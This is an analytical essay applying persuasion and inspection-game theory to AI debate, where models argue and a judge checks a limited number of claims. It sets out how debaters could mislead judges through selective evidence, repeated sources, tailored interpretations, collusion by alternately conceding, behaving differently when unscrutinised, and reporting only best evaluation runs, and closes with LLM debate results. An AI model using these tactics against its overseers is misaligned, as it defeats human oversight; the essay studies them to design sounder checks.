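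In the experiments on trade, auctions, voting and disclosure that Eyster and Rabin analysed, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than fully correct reasoning did, except in one condition of one experiment. However, an experiment on jury voting directly supported the model only for large juries, not for small ones. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extended the idea to games with several stages, which are closer to a debate with replies.

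In the ten-claims example, a fully cursed judge is the naive judge, since she thinks that Alice's choice of claims has nothing to do with which ones are true. A partly cursed judge puts probability χ on this and probability 1 − χ on Alice choosing true claims on purpose. Four random claims would all pass with probability 1/3 if Alice were right and 1/210 if she were wrong. After four passes, the judge's odds are therefore

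[(1 − χ) + χ/3] to [(1 − χ) + χ/210].

This gives 99 percent at χ = 1 but only 57 percent at χ = 0.5. In this model, a judge who takes seriously the possibility that Alice chose her best claims avoids most of the overconfidence, even if the judge isn't sure that Alice did so.

### One fact counted several times

Random checks don't help a judge who mistakes repetition for new evidence. Suppose a randomly chosen claim of Alice's passes its check, and she then produces three more reports that rely on the same source. The judge's confidence should still be 67 percent. A judge who treats all four reports as independent doubles the odds four times, to 16 to 1, which is 94 percent.

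This is correlation neglect, and Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, show how far a persuader can exploit it. Their receiver interprets each signal correctly on its own and goes wrong only in combining them. If *p* is her prior for an answer and the *m* signals would separately justify posteriors μ₁ to μₘ, her combined belief in that answer is proportional to

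μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μₘ / *p*^(*m*−1).

The courtroom prosecutor can use this to win almost every case. With one report, a flag has to raise the odds of guilt from 3:7 to 1:1. If he submits the same finding as ten seemingly independent reports, each has to raise the odds by only about 9 percent, so he can flag 92 percent of innocent defendants.

| Copies of the same report | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted |
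|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 76 | 46 |
| 10 | 94 | 64 |

A sender with a fixed goal needs only to repeat signals. Levy and colleagues also consider a sender who wants the receiver to be wrong whichever answer is true. The receiver starts out thinking both answers equally likely, and the sender succeeds if the receiver ends up giving the true answer a probability of one third or less. With one signal, the sender succeeds a third of the time. Copying a signal can never raise the success rate above one half, because evidence for an answer has to appear more often when that answer is true than when it is false.

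The sender does better with signals that disagree in a planned way. Suppose there are ten signals, each right 60 percent of the time. In a third of cases all ten are right, and in the other two thirds exactly four are. Each signal is then as accurate as the receiver believes, but when only four are right, she gives the true answer a probability of about 31 percent. The sender therefore fools her two thirds of the time, though she would always know the answer if she knew the pattern. As the number of signals grows, the rate at which the sender can fool her approaches 100 percent.

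Levy and colleagues call this a worst case, since their sender can commit to any pattern and their receiver suspects no correlation at all. Even so, an AI model can easily write many versions of one argument. Adding an opponent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, studies rival political campaigns aimed at voters who neglect correlation. Campaigners can still manipulate voters who understand each campaign correctly on its own, and competition increases polarisation among voters at the extremes.

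Some judges make the opposite mistake and treat separate evidence as repetition. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) describes a receiver who reads a report section by section, forms a belief from each section and averages the results. Suppose two of Alice's claims, drawn at random, both pass. Each pass alone would justify 67 percent confidence, and both together justify 82 percent, but this judge averages them and stays at 67. Her confidence would stay there however many random claims passed.

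### When the debaters explain the evidence

So far we have assumed that the judge knows how often the correct side's claims pass a check. In a real debate nobody gives her that number, and the debaters can argue about what a verified fact means. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study persuaders who add no facts and only propose ways to interpret what the audience already knows. They assume that the audience adopts whichever interpretation makes the known facts most probable, given its prior.

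In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially assumes that a single success rate applies to all the companies and that any rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. These assumptions are correct, and they imply a 57 percent chance that the next company will succeed. The persuader says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. On that assumption, the chance rises to 80 percent.

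The false interpretation also fits the results better. Two failures followed by three successes have a probability of 1/60, or 1.7 percent, under the true interpretation, but 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3 percent, if the rate changed after the second company. The persuader has seen the results and can place the change where it helps. An investor willing to consider any interpretation would go up to 99 percent.

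There is a limit to this, because an interpretation that fits well makes the facts unsurprising, and unsurprising facts shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the highest probability a persuader can give to any state is

(prior probability of that state) / (probability of the facts under the receiver's own interpretation).

Suppose one of Alice's claims, drawn at random, passes its check. On the correct interpretation, a pass had a 60 percent chance of happening and raises the chance that Alice is right to 67 percent. If the judge is open to any interpretation, Alice can raise it further, to 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent. Bob can use the same pass to give himself an 83 percent chance by arguing that debaters who are wrong list safe, trivial claims that always pass, while debaters who are right make bolder claims that pass only one time in five. A pass also has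 a 60 percent chance on his interpretation, so it fits the result as well as the correct one does. Schwartzstein and Sunderam think complete openness is unrealistic but expect the same pattern with judges who consider only some interpretations.

More evidence can make a judge easier to mislead. Any simple true account fits a long record full of chance results badly, which leaves more room for a false account that fits better. Evidence with only one possible interpretation makes the judge harder to mislead, and enough of it prevents the persuader from misleading anyone. A judge who can check only a few claims should therefore prefer checks whose results have only one possible interpretation.

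Competition often led to the truth when rivals disclosed hard evidence, but it doesn't when they offer competing interpretations. If Alice's interpretation moves the judge from 50 to 83 percent, Bob can offer one that fits the facts better and moves her less. Alice can do the same to him. If each debater's reward rises with the judge's confidence in its side, and the judge is open to every interpretation, the only stable outcome is an interpretation under which the facts were bound to happen and so favor neither side. The judge returns to 50 percent, ignoring a check that should have moved her to 67. Adding a second skilled debater can thus turn a judge's overconfidence into underconfidence.

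An honest debater in this contest often has to choose between the true account and a more persuasive false one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader who wants the receiver to hold correct beliefs often does better with a false account that leads to those beliefs and fits the facts more closely than the true account does. The debaters can give such accounts because they interpret the results of checks after seeing them. If both had to say before each check what a pass and a failure would mean, they couldn't fit their accounts to the result.

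### How skilled the judge thinks the debaters are

The correct figure of 50 percent after four passes is based on the assumption that Alice knows which of her claims are true. If she can't tell, her choices are effectively random and four passes do justify 99 percent. If there is an even chance that she can tell, the correct figure is 57 percent, by the same formula as for the partly cursed judge. A judge will therefore trust Alice too much after underestimating how well she can tell which claims are true, and too little after overestimating it.

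People may not adjust for this. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) ran an investment game in which participants could learn from other people's outcomes. They found strong selection neglect, which was more severe when the other people were more sophisticated and milder when different people's information was more correlated. If the same holds for debate, a judge who learned to trust passed checks while judging weak models would become more overconfident as models got better at choosing what to show.

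The judge's view of the opponent's skill matters even more. Suppose Bob picks three of Alice's claims, and two fail and one passes. If Bob is an expert, Alice is certainly right, because he would have found a third false claim if there had been one. If he picks at random, the same results give Alice a 12 percent chance of being right. A judge who mistakes Bob for an expert will accept an answer that she should reject. Developers can measure an opponent's skill by planting errors in answers and recording how many the opponent finds.

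Knowing that a debater's resources are uncertain doesn't fully protect the judge. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a sender who gathers evidence in private and then chooses what to disclose to a receiver who doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. Even though the receiver reasons correctly about this uncertainty, under general conditions the sender does as well as the prosecutor whose investigation was fixed in advance.

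### Unreliable checks and stubborn judges

Suppose each check gives the wrong result one time in five. A claim drawn at random from Alice's list then passes with probability 0.68 if she is right and 0.44 if she is wrong. A judge who trusts the check completely reacts too strongly to either result. After a pass, the judge is 67 percent confident that Alice is right, when only 61 percent is justified. After a failure, the judge is 25 percent confident, when 36 percent is justified.

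If Alice picks the claims to be checked, errors in the checks can make the judge trust her too little. She names a true claim first whether she is right or wrong, so a failed first check can only be a mistake, and the probability that she is right should stay at 50 percent. The naive judge lowers it to 25 percent. Five passed checks no longer prove Alice right either, because a false fifth claim can pass by mistake, so the probability should then be 80 percent.

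Economists often describe overreaction and underreaction with a rule from Grether. The judge's belief in each answer is proportional to

(probability of the evidence under that answer)^β × (prior)^α.

The exponents α and β both equal 1 for a judge who reasons correctly. A judge overreacts to evidence if β is above 1 and underreacts if it is below 1. If α is below 1, she gives her prior too little weight. After one pass, the judge who ignored the errors in her checks behaves as if β were about 1.6.

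De Clippel and Zhang show that the stretched-string method for finding the best experiment still works for this rule and many others. It applies whenever the judge's belief depends only on what the correct belief would have been. The persuader first redraws the graph of his payoff to allow for her mistake. (Correlation neglect and averaging don't meet the condition, because the judge's belief then also depends on how the persuader packages the evidence.)

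They also consider conservative judges, who move only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. The next table applies this to the prosecutor, who knows the judge's bias and designs his investigation around it. The judge's threshold is still 50 percent.

| Judge | True probability of guilt after a flag | Convictions per 100 | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreacts (β = 2) | 40% | 76 | 46 |
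| Reasons correctly | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| Moves 50% of the way | 70% | 43 | 13 |
| Moves 30% of the way | 97% | 31 | 1 |
| Moves 20% of the way | None is high enough | 0 | 30 |

A moderately stubborn judge is badly underconfident but makes far fewer mistakes than the calibrated one, because the prosecutor has to bring her better evidence. If she is too stubborn, even proof of guilt leaves her belief in guilt below 50 percent, and she acquits everyone. De Clippel and Zhang find the same effect of bias in a model of a firm and a customer, where a customer biased against the product can end up with better purchases because the firm recommends only higher-quality products.

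Stubbornness helps only if the persuader can supply stronger evidence and knows that the judge requires it. When the evidence is fixed, as when the checks are chosen at random, a stubborn judge wastes some of it. De Clippel and Zhang also show that no single ranking of mistakes holds for all persuaders. For any two different rules that meet their condition and never turn two different correct beliefs into the same belief, some persuader does better against the first rule and another does better against the second. But for persuaders who want the same verdict whatever the truth, as debaters do, they show that a less conservative judge is always at least as good a target as a more conservative one.

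A biased judge also gives the persuader a reason to control when to release evidence. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) notes that a sender never gains from releasing information in stages if the receiver reasons correctly, but often does if the receiver is biased. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also studies gradual release to biased receivers. This suggests that a developer can test judges by showing some of them all the evidence at once and others the same evidence in instalments. If the two groups' final beliefs differ, at least one group is making a mistake, and the developer can tell this without knowing the right answer.

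Debaters can learn to exploit these biases in training. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated courts from historical London trial records and had language models play judges who followed different rules for updating their beliefs, including Grether's. Small models trained against a variety of these judges changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against judges who reasoned correctly.

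| Judge's error | Direction of miscalibration | Who gains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats claims a debater picked from its own list as random | Too much trust in that debater | The debater who picks, above all when wrong | Draw checks at random, or check equal numbers on both sides |
| Treats claims the opponent picked as random | Too little trust in the debater under attack | The opponent | Tell the judge who picked, and how many errors a right side usually makes |
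| Ignores silence | Too much trust in the silent side | The side with something to hide | Tell the judge how much each side could have shown, and give feedback on past verdicts |
| Counts related evidence as independent | Too much confidence | The side that repeats itself more | Trace each item to its source and count each source once |
| Averages independent evidence | Too little confidence | The side with the weaker case | Combine the evidence by multiplying odds |
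| Accepts an explanation made up after the result | Too much movement with one debater, too little with two | A lone persuader, or the side the prior favours | Make debaters say before each check what the result would mean |
| Overestimates the opponent's skill | Too much trust in claims that survive attack | A debater with hidden errors | Measure how many planted errors the opponent finds |
| Ignores errors in checks | Too strong a reaction to each result | The side that a mistaken result favours | Measure the error rate, and repeat important checks independently |
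| Underreacts to evidence | Too little confidence | The judge, if the persuader must then bring stronger evidence; otherwise the side with the weaker case | Correct the judge's stated confidence when the evidence is fixed |

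## What binding commitments by judge and debaters change

Several remedies for miscalibration are rules, such as drawing checks at random or checking equal numbers of claims on each side. A rule changes how a debater argues only if the debater expects the judge to follow it even when the judge would prefer not to. Commitment also matters for debaters. The courtroom prosecutor's plan worked only because he was legally required to follow it.

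### Why a judge would bind herself to check

Suppose a debater has a sound case 30 percent of the time. When its case is unsound, it can concede and earn 0, or make a false claim. If it makes a false claim, it earns 1 if the judge accepts the claim and loses 3 if she catches it. The judge loses 0.1 each time she checks a claim and 1 each time she accepts a false one. A check always reveals the truth. Economists call this an inspection game and use it to study arms control and tax audits.

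If the judge checks a share *q* of claims, a false claim earns on average

(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 1 − 4*q*.

This is zero when *q* is 1/4, so a judge who commits to checking a quarter of claims (or very slightly more, to break the tie) removes the gain from lying. The debater then makes a claim only in the 30 percent of cases where it is right. The judge checks a quarter of those, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0075 per case.

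But once the lying stops, her checks never find anything. A judge who decided case by case would stop paying for them, and the debater would start lying again. In equilibrium, the debater lies just often enough to make her indifferent between checking and accepting. A check costs 0.1 and saves her 1 if the claim is false, so one claim in ten must be false. If the debater lies in a share λ of its unsound cases, then

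0.7λ / (0.3 + 0.7λ) = 0.1,

which gives λ = 1/21. It makes a claim in a third of all cases, and each claim costs the judge 0.1 on average whether she checks it or not, so her expected loss is about 0.033 per case.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge commits to checking | Judge decides case by case |
|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 0 | 33 |
| Checks | 75 | 83 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 25 |
| Judge's total loss | 7.5 | 33.3 |

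The judge checks a quarter of claims with or without the commitment. The debater's average reward is also the same, so only the judge benefits from the commitment.

A harsher penalty helps the judge only if she commits. If the debater's penalty for being caught is 9 instead of 3, a judge who commits can deter lying by checking a tenth of claims, and her loss falls to 0.003. Without commitment, the debater still lies in 1/21 of its unsound cases, because that rate depends on the judge's payoffs and not on the debater's. The judge checks less often, but her loss stays at 0.033.

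Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe an inspector who acts as a leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. A government or company may find it hard to keep this commitment once inspecting seems wasteful. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can solve this problem for tax audits by delegating them to a manager with a simple incentive scheme, which achieves as much as full commitment would. An AI developer can write the checking rate into the training software. The debater learns the rate from its rewards rather than from an announcement, so the developer has to keep checking after lies have become rare.

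### What an honest debater stands to gain

This result depends on the penalty of 3. In an ordinary debate, only winning or losing counts. If the developer assigns a debater the wrong side, it will lose whether it concedes or the judge catches it lying. A false claim therefore can't hurt it and may win it the debate. To deter lying, the judge would have to catch every false claim. If each check misses one false claim in ten, the debater still does better by lying, even when she checks everything.

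More generally, let *W* be the reward for a successful lie, *L* the reward after being caught, and *H* the reward for honesty. Lying doesn't pay if (1 − *q*)*W* + *qL* is at most *H*, so the judge has to check at least a share

*q* = (*W* − *H*) / (*W* − *L*).

| Reward scheme | Successful lie | Caught lie | Honesty | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
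| Penalty of 3 for a caught lie | 1 | −3 | 0 | 25% |
| Reward of 0.75 for conceding | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Free choice of side, where the truth wins 80% of the time | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 20% |

The reward for conceding and the penalty are the same scheme on different scales. Adding 3 to every reward in the second row and dividing the result by 4 gives the third row. A developer who dislikes large penalties can therefore get the same deterrence by rewarding concessions.

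Penalties can discourage honest debaters when checks are unreliable. If checks wrongly flag one sound claim in ten, the penalty is 39, and the judge checks a quarter of claims, a sound claim earns nothing on average, and the debater may as well stay silent. The judge can avoid this by checking less often as the penalty rises. If checks catch 90 percent of false claims and the judge checks just often enough to deter lying, a sound claim earns about 0.89 whatever the size of the penalty. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector who announces the procedure induces legal behaviour even when inspections can raise false alarms. But very rare checks cause a separate problem in training. If the judge checks one claim in a hundred, a model will make about a hundred false claims before it is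 first penalized.

The developer can also use a reward for conceding to set how confident an unsure debater must be before it argues. Suppose the judge checks a quarter of claims and conceding earns 0.9. A debater that thinks its claim is true with probability *p* earns 0.75 + 0.25*p* on average by making it, so it makes the claim only if *p* is at least 0.6.

Rewarding a debater for conceding could lead to collusion. If the loser gets 0.75 for conceding and the winner still gets 1, the two debaters receive 1.75 in total instead of 1. Two copies of a model could learn to take turns conceding, regardless of which answer is right. The developer can prevent this by subtracting the 0.75 from the winner's reward, but a debater with the right answer would then earn more if its opponent kept lying and got caught than if the opponent conceded.

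Letting debaters choose their side removes the need to lie in order to win. If the truth always won, even a tiny chance of a check would deter lying. But when a false answer is easier to defend than the true one, a debater may choose the false one. Both debaters may also choose the same answer, and if they share a mistake, nobody will argue against it.

None of these schemes stops a debater from presenting only the true claims that favour its side. A penalty for false claims makes this selective use of evidence more attractive by comparison.

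### Random audits and scarce checks

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied commitments to check in finance. A firm knows how much its project earned, but an investor can find out only through a costly audit, so they agree in advance on when the investor will audit. If the rule can't involve chance, the best contract resembles a bond. The firm pays a fixed amount without an audit, unless its earnings are low, in which case it declares bankruptcy and is audited. Townsend then showed that random audits can make both sides better off. The reason can be seen in the inspection game, where checking a quarter of claims at random is enough to deter lying, and checking every claim would cost four times as much, or 0.03 per case.

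In some models of tax audits, the best policy also rewards people whose audited reports turn out to be true. A similar bonus could reduce the number of checks needed in AI debate. If debaters choose their side and the truth wins 80 percent of the time, a bonus of 1 for each claim that passes a check lowers the required checking rate from 20 to 10 percent.

The judge may have too few checks for even random audits to deter lying. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers how to divide a good among several people who each want as much as possible, when only some of them can be audited. The best policy combines targeted random audits with changes to how much people receive. In the inspection game, suppose the judge can make only 50 checks for every 300 claims. A false claim has a one in six chance of being caught and earns 1/3 on average. If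 the developer lowers the reward for an unchecked claim from 1 to 0.6, a false claim earns (5/6 × 0.6) − (1/6 × 3) = 0 on average. Debaters then no longer gain by lying, but honest debaters also earn less for unchecked claims.

### When the judge gains nothing from commitment

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) identifies a large class of situations in which commitment doesn't help the decision maker. In its example, a dean wants to set a professor's salary as close as possible to what the professor is worth, and the professor wants it as high as possible. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30.

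If the dean makes no promises, professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, and because the dean can't tell them from professors with no news, both groups get their average value of 50. To persuade a professor to reveal bad news, the dean would have to promise at least as much for it as for silence. But the dean wants the bad news only in order to pay less, so that promise wouldn't help. The best policy the dean could commit to is therefore the same as the outcome without commitment.

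This result requires that the professor always prefers a higher salary and can show all or any part of his evidence. He must also slightly prefer to reveal everything when he gains nothing by hiding it. Hart and colleagues show how the result fails if his preferences depend on what he knows. Suppose half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news want a salary as close as possible to 50, since a higher one brings unwanted duties. Without commitment, everyone stays silent and gets 45. If the dean instead promises 35 for bad news and 65 for silence, a professor with bad news loses nothing by revealing it, because both salaries are 15 away from 50. The dean's average squared error falls from 225 to 25.

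The main result also suggests that a judge shouldn't promise to ignore silence. In the first example, a dean who paid silent professors 60, as if none of them were hiding anything, would raise the average squared error from 150 to 225. Hart and colleagues apply this argument to the right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's refusal to provide information.

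Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several competitors, such as departments that each want a new post. They find that the decision maker needs neither commitment nor randomness, and that each competitor's best strategy doesn't depend on what the others know or do. They assume that everyone can present all their evidence, that one competitor's information reveals nothing about another's, and that competitors with different information rank the outcomes in either the same order or the reverse order.

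AI debate meets the last condition but often not the others. A word limit can prevent a debater from presenting all its evidence. The two debaters' evidence is also related, because if one has a strong case for its answer, the other probably has a weak case for the opposite answer.

Ben-Porath and colleagues also warn that the result need not hold when verification is costly for the decision maker, which explains why commitment is valuable in the inspection game. The dean only has to interpret what the professor hands over, whereas the judge in the inspection game has to keep making costly checks that find nothing. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge could follow her checking rule without commitment because her one check was free.

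People may also behave differently from the professors in the model. In a study also titled *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay tested the prediction in the laboratory and found that commitment did have value, raising the rewards of the people with evidence and making the evaluations more accurate. They attribute this to an aversion to lying, which leads some people to reveal bad news even when it lowers their reward.

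In the dean's problem, suppose professors hide bad news only if silence pays at least 10 more. Without commitment, a dean who expected honesty would pay 30 for bad news and 60 for silence, and that gap of 30 would lead professors to hide bad news. If the dean instead commits to paying about 43 for bad news and just under 10 more for silence, professors reveal bad news, and the average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. If training gives an AI model a similar reluctance to hide evidence, a judge could use that reluctance only by committing not to punish bad news too heavily.

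### Asking the debater when checks are noisy

A check often gives only a rough indication of whether an answer is right. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, studies when a decision maker with such a check gains by also asking the interested party. In the paper's example, a firm deciding whether to promote a worker has his sales record and also asks him to appraise himself.

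If ability has only one dimension and a better record always indicates a better worker, the self-appraisal adds nothing. All good workers differ from bad ones in the same way, so every worker gives whichever description makes promotion most likely. If ability has several dimensions, the firm can let workers choose how they will be evaluated. Each worker then chooses an evaluation based on his strengths, such as technical or social skills.

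A similar choice could help a judge of AI answers. Suppose half of all answers are right. Half of the right answers rest on a sound proof and the other half on good data, while wrong answers have neither. The judge has a quick test for each kind of support, which passes good support 90 percent of the time and bad support 30 percent. Without asking the debater anything, her best rule is to accept an answer that passes either test, and she is wrong 29 percent of the time. If she asks the debater which test to use and relies only on that test, right answers pass 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 30 percent, so she is wrong 20 percent of the time.

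The judge doesn't need to commit to this rule. If debaters with wrong answers choose each test equally often, she learns nothing from the other test, so she has no reason to look at it. Silva shows that the decision maker doesn't need commitment in the general model either. But the debater has to choose a test before it knows the results. If it could run both tests first, it would choose one that passed, and her error rate would return to 29 percent.

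Silva also considers a person who knows which of several referees can best evaluate him. The decision maker should let him name the referee and follow that referee's recommendation. This works because the person knows which referee is competent but not which is lenient, whereas a model that has trained against a particular judge may know both about that judge.

### Whether training commits a debater

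The prosecutor committed to a plan that flagged the 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, so he had to let the other 40 go. A trained debater also looks committed in one respect, because its weights don't change during a debate and a developer can test it on questions with known answers to learn how often it makes false claims.

But training usually works against such a plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it earned a high reward in a particular case. If the judge convicts after every flag, the model misses a reward each time it fails to flag an innocent defendant, so training pushes it to flag more of them. If it flags even one more than the original 30, the chance of guilt after a flag drops below one half, and a judge who notices will stop convicting. For the model to learn the prosecutor's plan, its training would have to account for how the judge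 responds to its policy as a whole. That could happen if the developer retrained the judge often and the learning method gave the debater credit for the judge's later trust.

A fixed policy can also benefit the debater in the inspection game. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares an enforcer who commits to a strategy first with one who lets the offender move first and adjusts to the actual level of violations. A judge who measures a finished model's error rate and then decides how much to check is the second kind of enforcer. If slightly fewer than one in ten of the model's claims are false, checking isn't worth the 0.1 it takes, so the judge accepts everything. In 1,000 cases, the model gets about 33 false claims accepted, compared with 25 when neither side commits, and it is never penalized. The judge would do better to set the checking rate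 before training.

### Debaters that keep to their rule only sometimes

A model may usually behave as it did in testing but act differently when it expects no scrutiny. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender with similar partial commitment. The sender announces a reporting rule, and the report follows it with probability *x*. Otherwise, the sender secretly chooses the report after learning the truth.

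In the courtroom example, their model predicts that the prosecutor still wins 60 convictions as long as *x* is at least 4/7, and none below that. When he is free to choose, he flags everyone. He can make up for this by flagging fewer innocent defendants when the rule applies, until at 4/7 the rule has to be completely honest. Below 4/7, he flags too many innocent defendants whatever rule he announces, so the judge ignores the flags. She is right 70 percent of the time throughout, so she neither gains nor loses from his weaker commitment.

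A decision maker with more options can gain. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment of 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small investment of 1 if it is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and no investment if it is below 1/4.

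| Chance that the bank follows its rule | What the official report reveals | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Part of the truth | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Two thirds | Everything | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Less than two thirds | Nothing useful | 1 | 0.25 |

With full commitment, the leader chooses a reporting rule that leaves the firm's belief at either 1/4 or 3/4, and the firm does no better than with no report. When the bank follows the rule only two thirds of the time, the firm will trust good news only if the rule is completely honest, so the leader makes it honest and the firm gains. If the bank is any less reliable, the firm won't trust good news even under a completely honest rule.

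By this logic, a judge who awards a score might learn more from a debater she doesn't fully trust. But if she trusted the debater slightly less, she could learn nothing. A developer would find it hard to measure how often a model departs from its tested behaviour precisely enough to know whether it has passed that point.

### Debaters with no commitment at all

A debater with verifiable evidence may not need commitment. Arieli and Stewart showed that a sender who experiments in secret can do as well as one who commits.

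In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer buys if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. With full commitment, the seller can make a sale two thirds of the time. Without it, the customer doesn't know how many tests the seller ran. Suppose the seller can always run one test, and after each test has a 50 percent chance of being able to run another. The seller uses a test that a good product always passes and a bad product passes by luck one time in five, repeats it as often as possible, and shows the customer a pass if it gets one.

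A pass on a single test would justify 83 percent confidence. But a third of bad products pass at least once, so a customer who accounts for the hidden tests is exactly 75 percent confident and buys. The seller again makes a sale two thirds of the time. A customer who ignored the hidden tests would be overconfident, like the judge who let Alice choose which claims to check.

The result requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment and that the receiver can respond harshly enough to punish the sender for unexpected disclosures. If a debater is rewarded only for winning, the judge can always punish it by ruling against it. An AI agent that reruns an evaluation and reports its best score could therefore steer a careful judge as effectively as an agent bound to a reporting rule. Logging every run would reveal that the agent reported only its best score, but the agent could still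 choose which test to run.

What the judge can verify affects that choice. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who gathers information privately and can misreport the findings only within limits. If the sender can already prove something better than the prior, making more kinds of findings verifiable acts like extra commitment power and helps the sender. The receiver does best when only conclusive good news is verifiable.

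In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who can verify any finding will choose his original investigation and win 60 convictions. If the judge can verify only conclusive proof, weaker findings don't help him, so he investigates fully and wins 30 convictions, and the judge is always right. A tool that certifies partial evidence for an AI debater could therefore make the judge's decisions worse. This argument assumes that conclusive evidence is available, which is not the case for many questions put to AI models.

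### Commitment in the laboratory

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested whether people use commitment as the theory predicts. A computer draws a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earns money for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns money if the receiver guesses red. The sender first chooses a public rule for what to say about each colour. With a known probability, the message follows that rule. Otherwise the sender sees the ball and can secretly change the message. In some sessions senders could say anything, while in others they could only tell the truth or stay silent.

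In theory, commitment makes messages more informative when the sender can lie and less informative when the sender can't. A sender who can say anything needs commitment to be believed at all. A sender who can't lie would have to reveal everything without commitment, because of unravelling. Commitment lets this sender promise to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that silence becomes evidence for red, the color the sender wants the receiver to guess. With full commitment, both settings should be equally informative.

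In 2017, Fréchette and colleagues presented early results from 384 participants. The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess, where 0 means the receiver learned nothing and 1 means every guess was right.

| Chance that the message follows the rule | Verifiable: theory | Verifiable: observed | Unverifiable: theory | Unverifiable: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
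| 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Commitment changed the results in the predicted directions, but by much less than predicted. Senders understood part of its purpose. When messages were unverifiable and followed the rule 80 percent of the time, senders chose fairly informative rules, but the messages they chose after seeing the ball carried no information. When messages were verifiable, as predicted, senders revealed more after seeing the ball than their rules committed them to reveal.

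Other senders behaved as if they had no commitment. With full commitment and verifiable messages, about half of the choices roughly fitted the predicted strategy of staying silent about red balls. In another third, senders announced red balls and hid blue ones, as someone without commitment would. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. It led some senders to reveal too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they weren't.

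Receivers also made persuasion harder than the theory assumes. In a 2019 working paper, Fréchette and colleagues reported that receivers were too sceptical of unverifiable messages when senders had substantial commitment. The sender's most profitable strategy against them was still to hide some information, but slightly less than predicted. The prosecutor's plan relies on a judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly one half. But in two other experiments, receivers with that belief chose the sender's preferred action only about half the time.

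In theory, verifiable messages are no more informative than unverifiable ones under full commitment, but in the experiment the correlation was three times as high with verifiable messages. If AI debaters make similar mistakes, a developer would gain more by making their claims checkable than by binding them to a reporting rule. A model trained over millions of debates may learn to use commitment better than people did in 25 rounds, which would shrink the advantage of verifiable claims.

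## Experiments with language models as debaters and judges

Language models can play every role in these games, so researchers can run thousands of debates on questions with known answers. Most have tested whether debate helps a judge who cannot check any claims, and few have given the judge a limited number of checks.

In early experiments, whether debate helped judges depended on who could see the evidence. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that when only the debaters could read the story, people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy if the debaters were human, but not if they were GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from judges but used stronger models as debaters, and found that judges did better as the debaters became more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also covered questions with no hidden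 text, where judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

### When a few checks are worse than none

In 2026, one researcher tested a verification budget directly. A language model invented three fictional continents, with about a page of politics and history for each, and wrote 106 questions about them. Each question had a plausible wrong answer and a correct answer that drew on several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, read the relevant page and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each. The researcher ran three debates per question, 318 in all.

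Each judge read the debate but not the page. Before deciding, it could ask an oracle whether the page supported a particular assertion. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model, which had the page and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was the same model as the debaters, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

| Queries allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
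|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

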